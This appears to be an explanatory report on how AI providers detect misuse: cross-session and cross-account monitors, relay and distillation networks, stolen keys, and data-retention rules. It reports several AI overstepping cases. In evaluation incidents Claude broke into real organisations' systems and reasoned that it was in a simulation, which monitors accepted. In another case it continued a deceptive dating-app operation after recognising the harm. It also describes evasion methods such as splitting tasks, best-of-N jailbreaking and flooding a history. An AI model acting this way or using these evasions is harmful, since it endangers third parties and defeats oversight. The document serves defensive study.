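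Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, is designed to avoid this by storing only information chosen in advance. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. A model reads the answers from each session and identifies which components they contain. The detector adds these to a permanent inventory for that user and raises an alarm when the inventory contains enough components of any one kind of attack.

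In a test on 336 cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6 percent of attacks. Picking out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judging those together caught 72.0 percent, and Magnet caught 75.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's inventory added only a little. Its advantage was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one suspicious session. With 25 copies, the 20-message method's detection rate fell from 59 to 43 percent, while Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 percent. Adding innocent sessions had little effect on any of the methods.

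Magnet's precision was about 95 percent, but Isak and Dressman tested it on a balanced mix of attacks and innocent use. If exactly half the cases were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 6 of the 168 innocent users, or 3.6 percent. Magnet also can't detect an attack that the experts haven't listed.

Magnet was designed for individual users, which is a bigger problem for detecting misuse in organizational traffic. Suppose an attack has three components, and each appears in 1 in 10,000 innocent sessions. A person with 100 sessions has about a one-in-a-million chance of collecting all three by accident, while an organization account with 100,000 sessions is almost certain to collect them. If the retailer doesn't send separate identifiers for its shoppers, their unrelated requests will all go into one inventory, and the retailer will eventually appear to have assembled an attack.

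If a provider divides the history too finely, people who work together can each stay below the threshold and avoid detection. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that stored history helps only when the provider adds it up over the same group of people who are sharing the results.

### Looking across accounts

A provider may not know which accounts belong together. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to find related work by its content. They first built a test attack in which one model divided a hacking exercise into ordinary-looking engineering tasks and gave them to agents in separate accounts. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one session, but only about 20 percent of those split across accounts.

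One monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious enough on its own, a language model reads the most relevant requests together and decides whether they form an attack. About 99 percent of requests skip this last step and have almost no delay. In simulated traffic, the monitor detected attacks up to 31 percent earlier than a standard monitor.

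In these tests, innocent conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to 1, and the advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew. A real provider might have thousands of innocent conversations for each harmful one. The monitor also had a fairly easy distinction to make, because the innocent traffic consisted of coding, web and chat sessions, while the rules treated every hacking exercise as forbidden. With real customers, many of the most suspicious groups might consist of security companies doing similar work for different clients.

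### What investigators can add

A human investigator can read an account's sessions side by side, look up a company, compare an app with its advertising, and ask other providers what they have seen. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian media operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from an outside research group.

In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager had Claude find suppliers, write requests for price quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane on its own. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that explicitly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who saw those briefings alongside the price requests would have understood what the requests were for.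 Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account.

The dating-app network was harder to recognize from its traffic. In two weeks, Claude sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 real users while posing as more than 4,700 invented people. The apps deceived users by advertising their members as human, which an investigator would learn from the advertising, not the messages. Still, in a small number of the cases Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but carried on, and a monitor that read the reasoning might have noticed.

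Investigators' time is limited, so which accounts they examine depends heavily on what the automated layers flag. If an account never produces a suspicious exchange, session or summary, investigators may not examine it unless they receive an outside tip.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only banned accounts with enough detail about the activity to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

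Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. The researchers chose addition so that working malware could score highly even if no one had used it yet. The score therefore indicates how much attention a case deserves, not whether an attack will succeed.

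The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found more people asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. Attempts to list a network's user accounts, for example, became more common, while phishing became less common. This is reasonable evidence that attackers' behavior changed, but the same pattern could appear if Anthropic had started catching different attackers.

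Technical skill was a weak indicator of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was no better an indicator. The median account used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The account with the maximum score, which belonged to an espionage campaign, used 30. That campaign stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction.

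Their explanation is that the model now supplies much of the skill, so unskilled people can attempt things that once required experts. This is plausible, and Anthropic's other cases support it. But the study has no comparable figures from before people used AI this way, so it can't show that skill used to be a better guide. The selection could also weaken the correlation, because if the most skilled attackers are good at avoiding bans, the sample contains few of the people who would show that skill matters.

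The study also has no comparison group of legitimate accounts. About 84 percent of the banned accounts sought help with avoiding defences, but a company hired to test its clients' defences might do the same. Without knowing how often legitimate customers ask for this help, a provider can't tell how suspicious such a request is.

Above all, a sample of banned accounts can't show how many attackers Anthropic missed or what they were like. The company could have published much the same study whether it had caught 90 percent of the attackers or 9 percent.

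### When legitimate work looks like an attack

Virologists, like security testers, can make honest requests that look like an attacker's. They study what makes a virus spread or cause severe disease, partly to recognize dangerous strains early.

Anthropic's biology cases show that judging a request can depend on facts outside its text. Its classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference from the classifier. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and this was expert work on new molecules with possible medical uses. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it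 searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't separate good from bad purposes in work like this, and that the most capable biology models should be available only through programs for trusted users. It already directs some higher-risk cybersecurity requests through its Cyber Verification Program, so that network defenders can keep using its models for work that attackers also do.

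Verifying customers gives the provider evidence about purpose that the request itself doesn't contain. In a hypothetical example, attackers are behind 1 in 50 requests to test a server for weaknesses when the customer is unverified, but 1 in 5,000 when the customer is a verified security firm. The provider could reasonably block or question the unverified customers who make this request and let the verified firms work.

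But the provider has verified the firm, not a thief who steals its key. The thief would get the same relaxed checks, and attacks would blend in with the firm's normal work. The 1 in 5,000 figure would no longer apply to requests made with that key, but the provider wouldn't know that. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs.

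A provider could limit the damage by granting the exemption to one key that works only from the firm's network, instead of to the whole organization account. It could also ask the firm to register the systems it has permission to test. A stolen key would then be less useful for attacking anyone else, although registration would take work and some clients might not want to be named.

### How much does a search of old records miss?

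A provider can also search its stored records for harm it overlooked at the time. There is usually no way to know how much such a search misses, but Anthropic's searches of its own test records give some indication.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude was supposed to attack a simulated target but reached the internet and broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts of runs with internet access that the search had missed.

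The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic says it used this approach because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The failure was therefore in coverage, since a reviewer can't find an incident in transcripts it never received, however well it judges the ones it has. A provider whose logs are spread across several products and cloud platforms could easily make the same mistake.

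Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, to Claude for review. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of a high detection rate. A search with a 50 percent chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6 percent of the time if the chances were independent. They probably weren't, since the same outside company built the tests that produced all four incidents.

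The search was also easier than most because Anthropic owned the records, knew what kind of event it wanted to find, and was looking for attacks in which each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. No customer was trying to hide anything, either. Even so, the model's own words were a poor guide to what had happened. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that only 1 percent of the model's reasoning in the fourth incident raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated organization, so searching for expressions of doubt would have turned up little.

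Anthropic also tested whether some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterward, would have caught the three original incidents. They would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. An attacker who describes a real break-in as an authorized test might mislead a monitor in the same way.

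## What if the customer is passing on other people's requests?

Most of the methods described so far compare an account with its own past or combine all of one customer's requests. Both approaches depend on the account having only one customer behind it, but a relay, which passes other people's requests to the model, may have thousands of users. A provider that finds a harmful request in a relay's traffic may have no way to separate the user who sent it from the others.

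### Routers, resellers and fronts

Many relays are ordinary businesses. An accounting program with a built-in assistant passes on requests from every firm that uses it, and OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one service. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) contrasts such openly run services with "transfer stations", which resell American models to people in China. The two work in much the same way, but transfer stations lack the providers' permission and get their access from different sources.

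Transfer stations usually charge about one yuan, or 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of usage. Qian says they keep prices this low partly by collecting free trial credits, reselling unused quotas and splitting flat-rate subscriptions among several people. Some also use stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how many. Lenhard (2026), in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, found an even cheaper offer of 425 yuan for $3,333 of Anthropic credit. That is about 2 US cents on the dollar. Lenhard gives the figure as 13 cents, but that appears to be the price in yuan.

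Chinese developers told Qian that some relays make their real profit by selling records of their users' conversations. Qian treats this as unverified.

The buyers are mostly ordinary users, and Qian lists students, professors, hobbyists, software developers and companies. The websites of the ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month, but this figure doesn't show how many people use the relays or how many requests they send. Willison (2026) notes that Lenhard relied mainly on one Chinese forum thread, and that the relays mostly run open-source gateway programs with legitimate uses. A provider that recognizes one of these programs therefore learns only that someone is pooling access, which an honest company might also do.

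A relay's operator can hide behind a front company. Anthropic says MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect the models' answers. That is plausible, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily buy them elsewhere.

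An honest company can become a relay by accident. Lenhard warns that resellers can send their customers' requests through a support chatbot that lacks strict limits on what it will answer. Resellers could do this to the retailer without stealing its key. The requests would come from the retailer's own servers, with its usual client software and system prompt, so several of the signals that can expose a stolen key would look normal. The provider would have to notice that shoppers had started asking for a lot of programming help.

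### An average that describes nobody

Suppose half of a relay's users chat with the model in requests of about 200 tokens, and the other half run coding agents that send requests of about 20,000 tokens. If both groups send the same number of requests, the average length is about 10,100 tokens, even though no user sends requests of that length.

A signature made of histograms would at least show the two groups separately. But a large relay already has some traffic in almost every category, at every hour and in many languages, so hardly anything a new user does will be unusual for the account.

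The account's total can also look steady when one user's activity changes. Suppose the relay has 10,000 users, and each user's daily requests have a standard deviation of half their average. If the users act independently, the standard deviation of the account's daily total is only about 0.5 percent of its average. A user who doubles their activity raises the total by 0.01 percent, or a fiftieth of that standard deviation.

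A covert relay may also spread each user's requests over many accounts, so that no single account contains all of one user's requests.

### SIM boxes

Phone companies have faced a similar problem with SIM-box fraud. In many countries, delivering a call from abroad costs much more than delivering a local one. If Alice calls Bob in such a country from abroad, a dishonest carrier along the route can send her call over the internet to a SIM box near Bob. A SIM box is a machine that holds many SIM cards, the chips that identify subscribers to a mobile network. The machine uses one of its cards to place a local call to Bob, and the carrier keeps the difference in price. To Bob's phone company, this looks like an ordinary subscriber making a local call, and Alice usually has no idea it happened.

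Murynets, Zabarankin and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis and detection of SIMbox fraud in mobility networks*, looked for SIM boxes in the call records of a large US phone company. Their data covered 500 devices that the company's fraud department had already identified as SIM boxes, and about 93,000 legitimate accounts. They computed 48 features for each device from a week of calls. The SIM boxes used many SIM cards, hardly moved, made many international calls, and placed at least a hundred times as many calls as they received.

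The researchers trained three classifiers on two-thirds of the accounts and combined their verdicts. The weights were 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43 and the threshold was 0.39, so the system flagged an account if the third classifier did or if both of the others did. On the remaining accounts, it missed 9 percent of SIM boxes and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of legitimate accounts.

Its accuracy was 99.95 percent, but calling every device legitimate would have been about 99.5 percent accurate. The false positive rate is more impressive, though it is based on only about three mistakes among some 32,000 legitimate test accounts.

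In the live network, Murynets and colleagues used a simple filter to exclude all but 0.02 percent of active accounts before classification. The filter removed devices that had used fewer than ten SIM cards and accounts already known to be legitimate. Some of those known accounts belonged to network probes, which phone companies use to test call quality. Probes can easily be mistaken for SIM boxes because they also use many SIM cards and call many numbers.

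An AI provider could similarly keep a list of declared routers and testing organizations, so that it doesn't keep mistaking them for covert relays. But Murynets and colleagues also exempted known corporate accounts. An AI provider that copied this rule would never examine a front company that had got onto the list.

### Traces left by the relaying

In *Boxed Out*, Reaves, Shernan and colleagues (2015) criticized methods based on call records because fraudsters can change how a SIM box behaves and even the device number it reports. They analysed the call audio instead. Internet calls lose small packets of audio, leaving brief silences or, if software fills the gaps, repeated fragments 20 milliseconds long. Their system checked for both in the audio arriving at the phone tower. It ignored audio lost over the radio link, since ordinary mobile calls lose some there too.

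Researchers bought a SIM box and played 100 recordings through both it and a normal phone. Their system caught 87 percent of the SIM-box calls and flagged none of the normal ones. Because the test included only 100 normal calls, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3 percent. In simulations it was 0.87 percent.

Because a false alarm could cut off someone's phone service, Reaves and colleagues proposed flagging a SIM card only if at least five of 20 calls sounded suspicious. The reported false positive rate was 1 percent, though it would have been less than one in a million if mistakes on different calls were independent. The mistakes were probably related because all 20 calls on each legitimate card came from one speaker, whose voice could be misclassified repeatedly. Reaves and colleagues suggested letting wrongly disconnected customers restore their service by confirming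 their identity.

SIM-box makers have since added features that imitate human calling habits and make cards appear to move around. Kouam, Viana and colleagues (2025) say in *SigN* that these features often defeat detectors based on call records, while privacy concerns and the cost of analysing every call have limited the use of audio. Their method measures how long a card takes to answer when the network checks its identity. SIM boxes fake movement by keeping the cards in one place and connecting them over the internet to radios elsewhere, which delays the answer. In tests on 12 phones and 7 SIM boxes, the shortest delay was 23 times as long for remote cards as for ordinary phones. Fraudsters can change how many calls a card makes much more easily than they can remove this delay.

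AI relays can leave similar traces. In *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem*, Schmalbach describes services that put many ChatGPT subscriptions behind one key. A user who switched between a relay's channels mid-conversation got an error because encrypted content from earlier in the conversation could not be verified. A provider could track how often such errors occur, as a sign that conversations are moving between accounts. An honest company that switches between two of its own accounts might cause a few, but probably not thousands a day.

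These traces are evidence of relaying, which is often permitted. Businesses lawfully use SIM boxes to connect office phones to mobile networks, and an openly run AI router also forwards requests. The provider still needs to know which relays have permission.

### Merchants with someone else's sales

Card companies call a version of this problem transaction laundering. A merchant approved to sell one thing, such as phone cases, processes payments for a business the card company has not approved, such as an illegal pharmacy. The cardholders and payments are real, but the payments are recorded under the wrong merchant's name. Comparing the shop's sales with those of similar shops might show something odd, but an investigator may have to make a test purchase from the pharmacy to find out what the payments are really for. An AI provider could similarly test a suspected relay by buying access from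 it, sending a distinctive request and seeing which account the request arrives from.

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a more open arrangement, in which one exchange provides services through accounts on another. ICIJ, an organization of investigative journalists, reports that the exchange Kyrrex ran some of its trading this way on a larger exchange, HTX. Such "nested" services are legal, but experts told ICIJ that they make illicit money harder to trace and let both exchanges deny responsibility. An AI router that keeps no records of its users could leave a provider in a similar position.

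### Relays that collect the answers

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers, usually to make a smaller or cheaper model. AI developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic prohibits competitors from secretly collecting Claude's answers for this purpose, and in 2026 it accused several Chinese companies of doing so on a very large scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the first accusation. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

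Anthropic attributed far more exchanges in its September report: over 151 million to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. For four of the campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate how busy each account was, assuming the accounts shared the work equally.

| Activity, as attributed by Anthropic | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
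|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3,000,000 | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days of collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Even the busiest of these accounts sent less than a thousandth of the retailer's daily traffic. A per-account volume limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would also catch nearly every real developer.

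Anthropic accuses two developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of forwarding their users' requests to Claude and keeping at least some of the answers for training. DeepSeek mainly forwarded requests from people using certain coding tools. Xiaomi instead recorded its customers' sessions and replayed them to Claude after the customers had left. Some of those sessions came from people who had reached Xiaomi through another company's routing service.

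One forwarded request shows how far removed the account holder can be from the person misusing the model. A user whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked Moonshot's model, Kimi, to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Moonshot sent the request to Claude through a relay network whose accounts mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic's records would have led first to an invented customer, then to the relay and then to Moonshot, none of which was the user doing the surveillance. That user did not know that Claude was involved.

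All of these attributions are Anthropic's. The February disclosure cites evidence including network addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also says that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Together these would make a strong case, but outsiders can't check them because the disclosure doesn't reproduce the underlying records. It also doesn't include any reply from the accused companies. Anthropic competes with them and used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

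Lichtenberg (2026) reported the February charges as allegations and placed them in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has warned of similar collection since early 2025 and that Google published its own account in 2026. These reports make it more believable that such collection happens, but they do not confirm Anthropic's counts.

Qian objects instead that Anthropic and the White House describe relays as if AI developers had created them to copy American models. In Qian's account, these developers are a few of the customers in a much larger market. If so, most accounts in a relay network may carry requests from people who have nothing to do with distillation, even when the network also serves a company that is distilling models.

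### Linking accounts into clusters

Since each account does so little, the provider has to work out which accounts are connected. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The content of the requests can also help. One request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Repetition within one account would be weak evidence of misuse, because the retailer's assistant also sends nearly the same instructions a million times a day.

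Linking accounts can easily merge unrelated customers. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so if coincidence links even one unrelated pair in a billion, the result is about 500 false links. If the provider treats all accounts connected by any chain of links as one cluster, a single false link could join a relay's 5,000 accounts to all the accounts of an innocent company. It would be safer to require several links between each account and the rest of the cluster, and to check whether the account's own requests fit the pattern.

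Shared network addresses are especially risky as evidence that accounts are linked. Anthropic says one of Alibaba's pools used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. According to the FBI (2026), people often do not realize that criminals are using their connection, which can happen through malware or an app that pays them for spare bandwidth. A consultant who works from home could therefore share an address with a relay's accounts without being involved in the relay.

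Payment and timing can mislead as well. An agency that builds support assistants for forty small shops might pay for all forty accounts with one card, run them on the same servers, give them similar instructions and update them at midnight. These links look much like the ones Anthropic found among DeepSeek's accounts, but the agency has no reason to hide them. The provider should expect a shared card if the agency's name is openly listed on the accounts, but the card is much harder to explain if the accounts are presented as forty unrelated businesses in different countries.

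When the evidence is unclear, the provider can ask for proof of identity before it closes an account. Anthropic does this when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. The check gives a wrongly linked customer a way to recover, as with Reaves and colleagues' disconnected phone users. But Qian reports that relay suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for them, which makes passing weaker evidence of honesty.

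### Naming an operator before acting

Closing accounts one at a time may achieve little against a network that has thousands more. Anthropic says it instead tries to attribute suspicious relay accounts to a specific organization, so that it can act against all of that organization's accounts together. Investigators then have to explain why each group of accounts belongs to the same organization, which should also make them less likely to group unrelated accounts by mistake.

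A cluster of accounts may have more than one organization behind it. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Qian says almost nobody runs the whole supply chain. One business registers accounts, another runs the relay, and others resell its service. A shared payment card might identify the business that registered the accounts, while the details attached to a request might identify an end customer. Attributing the whole pool to that customer would blame it for other people's requests.

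Identifying who sent a request may not show whether their employer was behind it. If the details on a request match a researcher at an AI company, they suggest that the researcher sent it, but the researcher might be buying cheap access for a private project. The employer is more likely to be responsible if many of its staff appear, the volume is too large for personal use, and the activity follows the company's release schedule, as Anthropic says MiniMax's activity did.

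Attribution also takes time, and the accounts keep working in the meantime. That may be acceptable for distillation, where each extra day adds somewhat more to a large collection. But waiting for attribution would be a poor reason to leave an account open while someone used it to break into a hospital. The provider can block the harmful requests first and work out later whose accounts they were.

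### Identifiers from honest intermediaries

An openly run relay can make most of this unnecessary by attaching a separate code to each end user's requests, as Vercel's gateway allows. Suppose a relay has 50,000 users, five of them harmful, and each day a detector flags all five and 0.1 percent of the rest. Without the codes, the provider sees about 55 flags a day, compared with an average of 50 if none of the users were harmful. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large, so the provider can learn almost nothing from the relay's total.

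With identifiers, the provider can see that the same five users are flagged every day while most of the others are flagged once, so it can review only those five. Without identifiers, its most drastic option is to suspend the router, which would cut off 49,995 innocent users.

Identifiers can also make the provider mistake two people for one. If two companies hash the username "admin" in the same way, they produce the same code for two different people. The provider should therefore assume that matching codes refer to the same person only when they come from the same account, unless the intermediaries have agreed on a shared system. But a harmful user who moves from one intermediary to another will then look like a new person.

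The codes are also only as reliable as the company that supplies them. A covert relay could invent a new code for every request or give all its users the same one. The provider can check for implausible patterns, such as 100,000 users who each send one request and never return, but a careful relay could avoid them.

Some honest intermediaries can't supply useful codes because their own customers are intermediaries. For example, a router may receive requests from a homework app that can identify which student sent each one. If the app doesn't pass on a code for the student, the router can identify only the app, and one student's misuse could cause every other student to lose access.

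## What can a provider detect if it may not keep the customer's data?

A provider can link accounts, search old records and add up a user's requests over a month only if it stores what people asked. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, with stated exceptions. Software can still check each request while the model answers it, but nobody at the provider can read the text later.

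Customers have to ask for zero data retention (ZDR). By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and these may include prompts and answers. When OpenAI approves a customer for ZDR, it leaves that content out of the logs, and the customer becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's rules.

### What the provider still has

Providers still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it can keep prompts and outputs where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps files that a customer uploads for repeated use until the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them. A customer's staff can also fall outside ZDR, as when a developer signs in to Anthropic's coding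 tool with a personal account.

The promise covers content, so the provider can keep other records. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from what customers write. A provider can still build much of an account signature by recording each request's arrival time, source address, model and token count. It loses the signals that come from the text, such as an unfamiliar system prompt.

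ZDR therefore probably interferes less with detecting stolen keys than with detecting harmful purposes. When a thief took METR's key, token counts alone would have shown the jump in usage, but not whether the thief was writing software or attacking someone.

A provider can also monitor activity within a session. OpenAI doesn't store conversations for ZDR customers, so the customer's software has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. A classifier can then read the whole session so far, unless the software has shortened it. It can't compare the session with earlier ones.

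| What the provider keeps | What it can look for | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | A key in use from a new network, a jump in volume, accounts that share an address | What the requests were for |
| Nothing after a real-time check of the content, except the classifier's result | Requests or sessions that are harmful on their own, and repeated flags on one account | A task split into harmless-looking parts across sessions |
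| All content for a rolling window, such as 30 days | Split tasks and related sessions within the window | Slower projects, and the details of thefts that come to light after the text has expired |
| A full archive | Patterns over any period, and harm that nobody knew to look for at the time | Work spread over accounts that the provider can't link |

ZDR usually combines the first two rows. The provider keeps the classifier results, but they do little to reveal split tasks, because each piece looks innocent on its own and is recorded only as "harmless".

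A rolling window helps only if all the relevant requests fit inside it. If someone requests five pieces of an attack a week apart, the requests span 28 days, so a 30-day window will briefly contain all of them. If the requests are twelve days apart, the window never contains more than three. The provider could keep short notes on each session after deleting the text, as Isak and Dressman's detector does, but a customer with strict confidentiality rules may object to the notes as well.

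### The 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough for its strongest models. From June 9, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, any organization that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let the provider keep its prompts and outputs for 30 days, even if it had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement for other models. Customers without ZDR saw no change.

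One of Anthropic's reasons for storing text was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each variation has an independent 0.5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 500 will is about 92 percent. This argument is weaker than it appears, because Anthropic already kept classifier results under ZDR, and if the classifiers flagged most of the failed attempts, hundreds of flags on one account would stand out. Anthropic's other examples, espionage and data extortion campaigns, support the rule better, because each request may look harmless on its own.

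The rule came with limits on who could read the data. Anthropic's staff could not see it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open conversations that automated systems had flagged. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

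### Why customers objected

Many customers had promised their own clients not to let outsiders hold or read their data. Anthropic says regulated firms understood the safety argument but had rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Adding a company that stores such data can also mean notifying every client and changing contracts.

The low precision of most detectors makes this objection stronger. Suppose a law firm sends 20,000 requests a day and a monitor flags 1 in 10,000. Reviewers could then open about 60 of the firm's conversations a month. If misuse is rare, nearly all of these will be ordinary legal work, and reviewers will have read clients' confidential information only to clear false alarms.

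Data-protection law is a further obstacle. The GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, allows a provider to store personal data only if it has a lawful reason and keeps the data no longer than necessary. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this restriction when it reports that storing the data would violate the GDPR. The length of the retention period matters, however, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that it had to be 30 days.

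Stored text can also reach outsiders through theft or a court's demand. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never stored their data.

The prospect of inspection can also deter legitimate work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the rule would have required it to expose the questions. As a result, the public did not get its independent measurement of one of the strongest models available. Nobody seems to have measured how often lawyers or doctors leave facts out of prompts for similar reasons.

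In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the report.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19, 2026, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep offering ZDR and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

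OpenAI began rolling the system out on September 22. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that examined OpenAI's technical guide, explains the steps:

1. A classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
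3. OpenAI keeps an index that tells its software where each record is, but no copy of the text. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock a record.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across the records. If they find one, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer receives a fuller alert and can choose to share the content if it wants to appeal.

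The choice of records in the first step matters a great deal for split tasks. Suppose the classifier refers none of the five innocent-looking pieces, and the sampling policy picks one request in ten at random. The stored records then have about an 8 percent chance of including at least two of the pieces and a 1 in 100,000 chance of including all five. OpenAI could do much better by sampling more heavily from accounts that already look odd. The one-in-ten rate is invented and may be far too low, but a system that stores only selected requests will miss some patterns that a full 30-day record would contain.

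OpenAI's promise also has exceptions for particular customers. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own servers, without human review unless the law requires it. It can also let its staff read content that its classifiers flag if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. An exception for one suspicious customer intrudes much less on the others than a rule for all customers, but OpenAI needs some evidence to know which customer to choose.

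### Anthropic's second design

Anthropic revised its data retention policy on September 1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes EFS, a system that lets customers keep the 30-day records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It had commercial reasons to listen. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

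Under EFS, Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of traffic and look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. The systems send any alert directly to the customer. The table compares the designs, assuming the customer turns on all the privacy options in EFS and manages its own keys under OpenAI's system.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
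|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google on their own services | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What automated systems read over time | All prompts and outputs from 30 days | Interactions that a classifier refers or a policy samples | A rolling window of traffic |
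| What signal comes out | A flag on a conversation | A category and severity for OpenAI, and a fuller alert for the customer | An alert without prompts or answers |
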